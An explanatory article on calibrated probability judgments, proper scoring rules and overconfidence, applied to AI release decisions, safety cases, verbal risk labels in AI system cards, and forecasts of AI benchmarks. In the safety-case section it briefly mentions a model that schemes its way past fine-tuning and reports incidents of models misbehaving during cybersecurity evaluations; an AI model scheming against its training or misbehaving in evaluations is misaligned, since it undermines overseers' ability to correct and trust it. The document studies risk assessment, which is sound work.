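# Calibrated human probability judgments in AI forecasting and oversight

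## What it means for a person's probabilities to be calibrated

A person's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the things they describe turn out to be true. If the things someone calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, that person is well calibrated at that level. Calibration matters for AI because many decisions about AI rest on someone's stated probability that systems will reach some capability by a given year, that a model will cause serious harm once a company releases it, or that an AI's answer is right. The methods for checking such probabilities predate these questions and come mostly from meteorology and from psychologists who gave people general-knowledge quizzes.

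### The definition and the calibration curve

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that date, gives the usual definition. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among those they assign a given probability equals that probability. If fewer are true, the person is overconfident, and if more are true, underconfident. The definition applies to sets of statements, so a single false statement assigned 70% doesn't show that a person is miscalibrated. But if someone assigns 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, that person is plainly miscalibrated.

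To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many probabilities assigned to statements that the researcher knows, or will soon learn, to be true or false. The researcher sorts the statements into bins by probability, such as 60% to 69%, and calculates the share of statements in each bin that are true. The curve plots that share against the bin's average stated probability. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal.

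How to read the curve depends on the question format. In many quizzes, people first pick an answer and then give their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Points below the diagonal then mean overconfidence. On a full scale from 0% to 100%, an overconfident person's curve is too flat, because events they give a 10% chance happen more often than that and events they give a 90% chance happen less often. A curve that sits below the diagonal along most of its length shows that the person tends to overestimate the chance of the event. Eight US Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City produced such a curve in 1951, with 1,095 forecasts that overstated the chance of rain or snow across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the forecasters were hedging, since the public forgives a false warning of rain more readily than a missed one.

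### Discrimination

Calibration by itself is cheap. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), a statistical paper on forecast evaluation, puts the point generally: reliability, which is the statisticians' word for calibration, is easy to achieve as long as nobody asks for information too. The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the degree to which a person's probabilities separate what happens from what does not. (Statisticians call this "resolution", a word that forecasting tournaments use for the settling of a question.)

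Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A forecaster might say 60% before every event that goes on to happen and 40% before every event that does not. These forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, but the probabilities are far too close to 50%. Anyone who has seen the record can read 60% as "yes". For this reason, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert hold that statistical correction can always repair reliability (calibration) after the fact but cannot add resolution (discrimination) that the forecasts lacked.

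Calibration matters partly because a person's probabilities are harder to correct afterwards than a weather model's. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised two difficulties. An expert who suspects that someone is adjusting his numbers may start adjusting them in advance, and the corrected numbers may no longer follow the rules of probability. Suppose a person gives three exclusive outcomes 60%, 20% and 20%. If we correct the 60% to 50% based on the person's record and leave the others alone, the three add up to only 90%. Correction also requires a long record on similar questions, which doesn't exist for many questions about new technology.

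### Scores that reward honest statements

A single number that reflects both properties makes it easier to compare forecasters. The most common is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a person who says 50% about everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version sums over all the possible answers, which doubles the score on a yes/no question, so readers sometimes need to halve published scores before comparing them.

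The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when people state the probability they believe. Suppose a person believes an event has probability *p* and states *r*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The person's choice of *r* affects only the second part of the right-hand side, which is zero only when *r* equals *p*. For someone whose belief is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The squaring is essential because, if the penalty were the plain distance between statement and outcome, the same person would expect to lose 0.42 by being honest and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. A tournament with that rule would encourage entrants to exaggerate.

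The other standard proper rule, the logarithmic score, sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability the person gave to what actually happened. The expected penalty is −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), and setting its derivative to zero again gives *r* = *p*. The two rules differ most over confident mistakes. If an event happens that one person had called 1% likely and another 0.1% likely, their Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who had said 0% would receive an infinite one. The logarithmic rule is therefore more sensitive on questions about rare disasters, but a single mistaken forecast of 0% can ruin an otherwise good record.

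Neither rule does much for a forecaster whose real incentives lie outside the score, as the rain forecasts from Salt Lake City suggest.

### Splitting the Brier score

Two people can reach the same Brier score for different reasons. The meteorologist Allan Murphy dealt with this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which divides the score into three terms: the uncertainty inherent in the events, the reliability of the forecasts and their resolution. For yes/no questions the division looks like this:

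Brier score = *ō*(1 − *ō*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²

*N* is the number of forecasts, and *ō* is the share of all events that happened. Group *k* holds the *n*ₖ forecasts with the same stated probability *f*ₖ, and *o*ₖ is the share of that group that came true. The first term is uncertainty, which is largest when half the events happen. The second is the calibration penalty. The third is discrimination, which is subtracted, so it lowers the score.

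Suppose a forecaster calls ten events 80% likely, and six of them happen. The forecaster calls ten others 20% likely, and two of those happen. Eight of the twenty events happen, so *ō* is 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

| Stated probability | Happened | Squared calibration error | Squared distance from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 of 10 | (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 |
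| 20% | 2 of 10 | (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0 | (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04 |
| Average | 8 of 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The score is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22. Someone who had said 40% for all twenty events would have scored 0.24, so this forecaster's knowledge improved the score despite the overconfidence. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the penalty would have been zero and the score 0.20.

That last figure overstates the benefit of the correction, because the correction relies on knowing how these twenty events turned out. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a decomposition computed from a finite archive gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same twenty statements would show an average penalty of 0.016 by chance, only slightly less than the observed 0.02, since the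 hit rate in a group of ten has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10.

The uncertainty term is also hard to interpret for a mixed set of questions. Murphy designed the partition for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, where the base rate is meaningful. In a mixed set, whoever writes the questions decides which answer counts as "yes", and Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that the uncertainty term then depends on that arbitrary choice. The term is meaningful again when people pick an answer and rate their confidence in it, because it then depends on how often they pick correctly.

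### Interval estimates and the forms of overconfidence

When the answer to a question is a quantity, such as a date or a cost, people can express their uncertainty as an interval estimate, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. If a person is calibrated, 90% of the true values should fall inside their 90% intervals (Kelly and Mandel, 2024, *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*).

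People are badly calibrated when they give ranges for unknown quantities. In the best-known early study, which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa wrote up in 1969, students at Harvard Business School gave low and high values, and the truth should have fallen outside them 2% of the time. It fell outside 46% of the time. A second group aimed to miss 0.2% of the time and missed 40%. A third group gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 47% of the true answers lay beyond them. Giving people data did not solve the problem. In a 1973 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people received years of past figures with each question, such as the quarterly consumer price index back to 1962, and 42% of the answers still fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by copying the historical minimum and maximum.

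Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this fault overprecision and separate it from two others that also go by the name of overconfidence:

- Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
- Overplacement is thinking one did better relative to others than one did. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her.
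- Overprecision is being too sure of one's beliefs, whatever they are. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five.

The distinction matters because people can be pessimistic about their scores and still too certain, like the students in the third example. Most quiz studies cannot separate overestimation from excess certainty. They ask people to rate the chance that a particular answer is right, and a rating that is too high counts as both. Moore and Healy found that about three quarters of the studies of overestimation used this design. They also found that underestimation and underplacement are common, while underprecision is rare.

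Labeling a person "overconfident" from one kind of test is risky. The 70 Canadian intelligence analysts whom Kelly and Mandel tested on city populations were overconfident in their intervals and, before any training, underconfident on true/false questions. Li (2024), in a conference poster, compared people across baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guesses of weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable from task to task. Overprecision might be a lasting trait, depending on how the researcher measures it.

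### The hard–easy effect

People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues report an experiment with psychology graduate students in which the weakest students were right 34% of the time on the hardest items, with an average confidence of 68%. On the easiest items, the same students were right 85% of the time, with an average confidence of 82%. Across 16 experiments, a group's average confidence correlated closely with its accuracy (0.91) but varied much too little. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

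In this work, psychology students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general knowledge questions. The two sets happened to be equally difficult for them, with 76% correct on each. Knowing more answers seems to help calibration, but the experiment found no evidence that expertise also gives people extra insight into the limits of their knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much of the hard–easy effect reflects a flaw in judgment. Quiz writers like questions on which sensible reasoning leads people astray, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, and nobody can be well calibrated on a test full of those. Peter Juslin argued in 1993 that people are well calibrated when the researcher draws questions at random from a natural class of things. In 2000 Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson added two statistical objections. First, on a confidence scale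 from 50% to 100%, people who have no idea of the answer can only err upwards and people who know it can only err downwards, so random errors alone will look like the effect. Second, researchers define difficulty by the share of correct answers and measure overconfidence by subtracting that same share from confidence, so chance variation in the share affects both measures. When they controlled for both problems, the effect almost vanished in their analysis.

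Moore and Healy offer an explanation in which people reason correctly and the pattern appears anyway. After a quiz a person has a rough impression *y* of her score and a prior expectation *m* from before she saw the questions. Bayes's rule tells her to combine them:

expected score = *αm* + (1 − *α*)*y*,

where the weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as her impression gets noisier. Say she expected 5 out of 10 and *α* is one half. If she really scored 9, she will on average guess 7, and if she scored 2 she will guess 3.5. She has underestimated herself on the easy quiz and overestimated herself on the hard one, with no bias in her thinking. She knows even less about other people's scores, so her guesses about them stay closer still to 5. This accounts for an otherwise odd finding: on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores and at the same time believe that others did better.

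Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves worried that the effect was an artefact of splitting a single test into hard and easy questions afterwards. They gave a hard test and an easy test to two new groups of people and got nearly the same curves, which rules out an accident of the splitting. The ends of the scale and the choice of questions remain possible causes, since the items came from the same sort of pool. On balance, the critics have a good case that the effect is weak evidence of a specific mental bias, and Edgar Merkle concluded in 2009 that practically every kind of judge will show it in realistic conditions. Whatever the cause, high probabilities on hard questions are likely to be too high, and a good record on easy questions is little reassurance about hard ones.

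### Who is well calibrated, and why

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, began attaching degrees of certainty to his forecasts in the early 1900s. Of the forecasts he marked "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful". The US Weather Bureau collected data on precipitation forecasts for three periods ahead from April 1967 to March 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the nearest period, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. For the most distant period, the average difference was 5 points. Forecasters also did well in two experiments where they gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed the true value 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time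 in one experiment and 21% in the other.

Kelly and Mandel add experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors to the list, and point out that all these groups get timely feedback. The bridge player learns within minutes whether the contract succeeded, and the forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Probability theory gives some support to this explanation. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on when a coherent assessor should expect to be calibrated. An assessor is coherent if her probabilities obey the axioms and she updates them by Bayes's rule. If she knows how all earlier events turned out before each new assessment, she should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, and for events she has no reason to tell apart, she should expect it only if she views them as independent. The theorems concern only her expectations,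 so they do not guarantee that she will be calibrated.

The evidence that feedback is the cause is only suggestive, because these occupations also deal repeatedly with the same kind of event and have familiar base rates. Murphy credited the Weather Bureau's results to years of practice with probabilities and to the data coming from real work. There are also counterexamples. One expert predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and learned every result, yet the only sign of improvement came in the first few days. In another study, 28 participants forecast temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead, and about 30% of the true values fell outside limits that should have missed only 2%. Prompt feedback probably helps but is not sufficient. Attempts to supply it in a short course have had mixed results. Kelly and Mandel's analysts improved on intervals but became even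 more underconfident on true/false questions.

### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Judging a person's calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose a person makes 50 independent forecasts at 80% and 35 of them come true, a hit rate of 70%. For a perfectly calibrated person, the standard error of the hit rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Any hit rate within two standard errors of 80%, from about 69% to 91%, is compatible with good calibration, so the ten-point shortfall doesn't show that the person is miscalibrated.

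If a person makes 64 forecasts at 80%, a hit rate of 70% is exactly two standard errors too low. But someone whose true hit rate is 70% will score above 70% about half the time, and a test that requires a gap of two standard errors would then miss their overconfidence. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 140 forecasts, all at 80%. Someone who uses the whole scale needs a similar number at every level that matters.

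Lichtenstein and colleagues ran simulations that support the same conclusion. They simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a test of 100 items, her chance of appearing perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half.

These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, and related questions can make a record look much longer than it is. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of various outcomes. The students were neither foreign-affairs experts nor practised in probability, yet their 1,921 assessments fell close to the diagonal. But those assessments covered only fifteen events, and the whole curve would have moved if two or three had gone the other way.

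Very small probabilities need the longest records to check. Suppose a specialist claims that a kind of failure happens in at most 0.1% of cases. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3,000. Supporting the claim at the usual 95% level therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A record of 300 cases without a failure supports only a claim of at most 1%. If one failure occurs, the 0.1% claim needs about 4,700 cases.

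## How a misstated probability changes a safety decision

Companies have to make decisions about rare disasters long before there are the thousands of cases needed to check a stated probability. The harm from a wrong probability depends on the decision it is used for, and some large errors do no harm.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a company can release a model now or first take a precaution, such as another month of testing. The precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. Releasing now has an expected cost of *pL*, while the precaution costs *C* either way. The company should take the precaution when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

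*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is $10 million and *L* is $1 billion, the threshold is 1%. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 0.5% chance of failure when models of this kind fail 2% of the time. The company releases the model and accepts an expected loss of $20 million to save $10 million. If another evaluator estimates 3% when the true rate is 0.3%, the company pays $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million.

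An error that stays on one side of the threshold changes nothing, however large it is:

| Stated | True rate | Company's choice | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | Release now | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3% | 0.3% | Precaution | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.9% | 1.1% | Release now | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 3% | 30% | Precaution | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | Release now | 5 | 5 | 0 |

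If the company makes the wrong choice, it wastes the difference between *pL* and *C*, where *p* is the true rate. The stated probability only determines which choice the company makes.

The Brier score, by contrast, penalizes misstatements according to their size. Saying 0.5% instead of 2% adds (0.005 − 0.02)², or about 0.0002, to the expected score. Saying 3% instead of 30% adds 0.0729, more than 300 times as much, even though that error does the company no harm here. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone's small probabilities are safe to act on.

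An error that doesn't affect this decision can still change another. Suppose the company is also considering a year's delay, which would cost 100 and so has a threshold of 10%. An evaluator who says 3% when the true probability is 30% leads the company to accept an expected loss of 300 to save 100. Since evaluators rarely know every decision that will depend on their estimates, they have a reason to be accurate across the whole scale.

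A needless precaution wastes at most 10, but omitting a necessary one can waste up to 990. Evaluators might therefore shade their probabilities upwards, as the rain forecasters in Salt Lake City seem to have done. This counts the size of the disaster twice, because the rule already includes it through *L*, and later readers can't tell how much of the number is caution. A company that wants to be more careful can openly lower its threshold instead.

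In practice the threshold is uncertain too. If the precaution removes only half the risk, the threshold doubles to 2%. If the loss might be 10,000 instead of 1,000, it falls to 0.1%. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an arrangement in which society sets the tolerable level of risk beforehand. Developers would estimate the risks, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare the results with the preset threshold. This would stop a company from adjusting the threshold to suit its release date, but the outcome would still depend on someone's probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues also complain that most published estimates only measure what a model can do. A capability score is an input to the probability of harm, so regulators can't apply the threshold rule to it until someone has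 estimated the remaining steps between capability and harm.

### Errors that compound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. Often every step of the argument has to hold. If there are five independent steps and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the people who stated those figures were overconfident and each step really holds 85% of the time, the chance is 0.85⁵, or 44%. Ten percentage points of overconfidence per step have become 33 points in the conclusion. (If a step fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true, so 44% is the chance that the argument works. The system could be safe for some other reason.)

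The drop is this large because all five estimates are too high. If the true rates were 90%, 92.5%, 95%, 97.5% and 100%, the errors would nearly cancel and the result would still be 77%. Overconfidence in all five is more realistic, since one team often writes the whole argument and wants the system to pass.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) call this motivated reasoning and recommend that reviewers inside and outside the company try to refute the argument. They expect the reviewers' biases to substantially offset the developers'. That is plausible, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Their best example is an outside review of a missile defense system, which uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch.

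Dependence between the steps also changes the result. With five steps at 95% each, the chance that all five hold is 75% if their failures never coincide and 95% if they always do. A common cause of failure therefore helps when every step must hold, provided the individual probabilities are right. It increases the risk when safeguards back each other up. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a disaster requires both to fail. That happens 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if the same flaw defeats both. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence would understate the risk tenfold.

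Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a safety case for cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three things had to be true:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

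Four supporting claims, about whether the evidence and the reasoning were adequate, brought the total to seven. The authors combined the probabilities in two ways, both from an existing method for safety arguments called Assurance 2.0. One is to multiply them, which assumes independence. The other adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower bound on overall confidence, however the claims depend on each other. The bound is exact when no two claims can fail together. (The paper's statement that it is exact when the failures are independent is a mistake.) With made-up probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and values for the supporting ones, multiplication gave an overall confidence of about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower bound was zero.

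The authors also calculated that, by either method, each of the seven claims needs a probability of about 99.3% for the overall probability to reach 95%. They think that would be extremely hard to achieve for claims about how organizations and attackers will behave, and these seven are a small part of a full safety case. Seven independent claims at 97% give only 81% overall, but very few people have a forecasting record that could justify saying 99.3% instead of 97%.

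Treating the claims as independent is unrealistic here, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, because the same budget and staff might support both the monitoring and the shutdown. Multiplication also gives a lower total to an author who writes down an assumption that a less careful author leaves out, even though both arguments depend on it. A low total therefore doesn't prove that a safety case is bad, and two totals are comparable only if the authors split up their arguments in similar ways.

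Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the individual probabilities. They ran the procedure ten times on eight possible objections to the safety case. The average probability that an objection would stand ranged from 19%, for a model that schemes its way past fine-tuning, to 73%, for attackers whose own data undermines the evaluation. The standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable. The probabilities could still be miscalibrated, because a biased procedure can repeatedly give similar wrong answers.

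Confidence in the argument is also different from the probability inside its conclusion, and mixing them up can hide most of the risk. Say a safety case concludes that the chance of a serious failure is at most 0.1%, and the argument has a 95% chance of being sound. If the argument is unsound, suppose the chance of failure is 20%. The overall probability could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%.

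Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A decision-maker with a 1% threshold who looked only at the 0.1% would wrongly release the model. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace models of risk, which trace the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe each is. They also note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect the dependence between events.

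### Verbal labels

AI companies often state their conclusions about severe risks in words. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026), Anthropic rated overall alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is the risk of catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic also called catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". A reader can infer which risk Anthropic considers smaller, but not whether it puts either below 1%.

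On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 changed the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed this to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. By September 22, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also described the risk as "low". Because the rating had changed before then, this wording does not by itself show that Opus 5.5 was a riskier model.

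Greater uncertainty can reasonably raise a small probability. Suppose an assessor was sure that a risk was 0.2%, but new incidents make 3% seem equally plausible. The assessor's probability is now the average, 1.6%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the decision changes even though nothing has shown that 3% is right.

A risk label can also stay the same while the risk goes up, so readers who see only the label will miss the increase. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the Opus 5 system card kept a similar qualification.

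OpenAI described a capability rather than a probability of harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. By September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed that Astra met it.

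"Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 90%. It also can't be scored, since it would have been just as correct if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. It still worked reasonably well as a trigger for precautions. OpenAI tightened its security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. If such steps do little harm compared with a major cyberattack, even a low probability justifies them, and the company doesn't need a precise estimate. For a step with much greater downsides, such as abandoning the model, the right choice could depend on whether the probability is 5% or 90%.

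People interpret such words very differently. In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, reported in 1964 that he had asked the colleagues who agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 24-country study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public interpret the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones.

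Official definitions differ as well. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as 0% to 10%, while the US intelligence community's standard defines it as 5% to 20%. Most of the first range and all of the second are above the 1% threshold in the release example.

Vague words have affected real decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. The officers who wrote the assessment meant roughly 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites an account in which General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on numbers. He thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings in the project.

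The problem grows when an argument combines several labels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims sit under it, two of which use "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, but how strong depends on the numbers behind the words. Purely for illustration, suppose a reader starts from even odds and takes "unlikely" as 20% and "somewhat unlikely" as 35%. Multiplying the odds gives

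(20/80)² × (35/65)² ≈ 0.018,

or a probability of about 1.8%. Another reader, who takes the same words as 10% and 25%, gets 0.14%. Those two readers would make opposite decisions at a 1% threshold while agreeing with every sentence. And if the four claims all rest on the same evidence, the combined probability should be no lower than 20% for the first reader and 10% for the second.

Outside reviewers can also criticize the reasoning behind a risk label, but the label gives them no figure to compare with their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier Anthropic argument that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this.

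### The objection that numbers give false precision

People who prefer to describe risks in words usually argue that a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. For example, "1.4%" is misleading if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Some engineers share this worry, including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0. They advise using its probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and Barrett and colleagues repeat the advice. Following it would mean relying on numbers least in the highest-stakes decisions.

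A more radical objection is that one-off events have no probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. One reply is that every event is unique in some respects, and whether it belongs to a class with a known frequency depends on how one defines the class. This reply doesn't tell an evaluator which class to use for a new AI model. But the company still has to choose between releasing the model and taking the precaution, and either choice treats the probability as above or below the threshold.

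Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to match common verbal categories. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories recommended to intelligence analysts, so the lost detail was not arbitrary. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

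Grouping different probabilities under one term worsens a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score. Suppose the forecaster gives some events a 60% chance and others 75%. US intelligence analysts would call both "likely", a term that covers 55% to 80%. Replacing both numbers with the middle of that range, 67.5%, adds 0.075², or about 0.006, to the expected penalty for each forecast.

Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions, which keeps the explanation that words provide. Their evidence is strong for the questions they studied, which were numerous and had known answers, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.5% one. For risks that small, the critics may well be right that the decimals mean little.

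An assessor who thinks a single probability sounds too exact can report more than one figure instead of using a word such as "low". Suppose the assessor thinks 0.2% and 3% are equally plausible, which gives an average of 1.6%. If the assessor reports both figures and says that either could be right, the company can calculate what further evidence is worth, which it couldn't do from the word "low". Without that evidence, the company takes the precaution and pays 10. If a test could reveal the true figure, the company would pay 10 half the time and accept an expected loss of 2 the other half, for an average of 6. The test is therefore worth up to 4.

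Numerical probabilities might still do harm if they make people overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to critics' fears, decision-makers who received them were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

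## How accurate human forecasts of AI progress have been

Many predictions about AI progress can now be checked against outcomes, though probabilities of AI catastrophe cannot yet be. Most of these predictions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to score AI systems. Since 2019, forecasters have greatly underestimated some benchmark scores, been about right on several, and greatly overestimated a few.

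### The Metaculus questions of 2019

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, when Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the results, the outcomes of 69 questions were known.

The analysis looked at where each true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If a forecaster is calibrated, about a tenth of the true values should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. The 69 results together were consistent with this pattern. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out when the results were combined.

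We can learn little about AI from some of the overestimates. One set of questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The size of the misses is more worrying, because when the crowd overestimated, the true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, we would expect four times as many values between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

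The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. (Higher is better on this version of the score, and spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero.) About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but even a perfect forecaster would not reach 100%. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread on only two thirds of rolls, because unlikely totals come up on the rest. Forecasts did not score worse on questions with longer horizons.

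### Steinhardt's contest, 2021–2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

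| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Part of the reason was that Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit explained his miss on MMLU, but that the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast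 for 2026.

The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the researchers had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single paper can sharply raise the record on a benchmark, so forecasting the record for an exact date partly means predicting when such a paper will appear.

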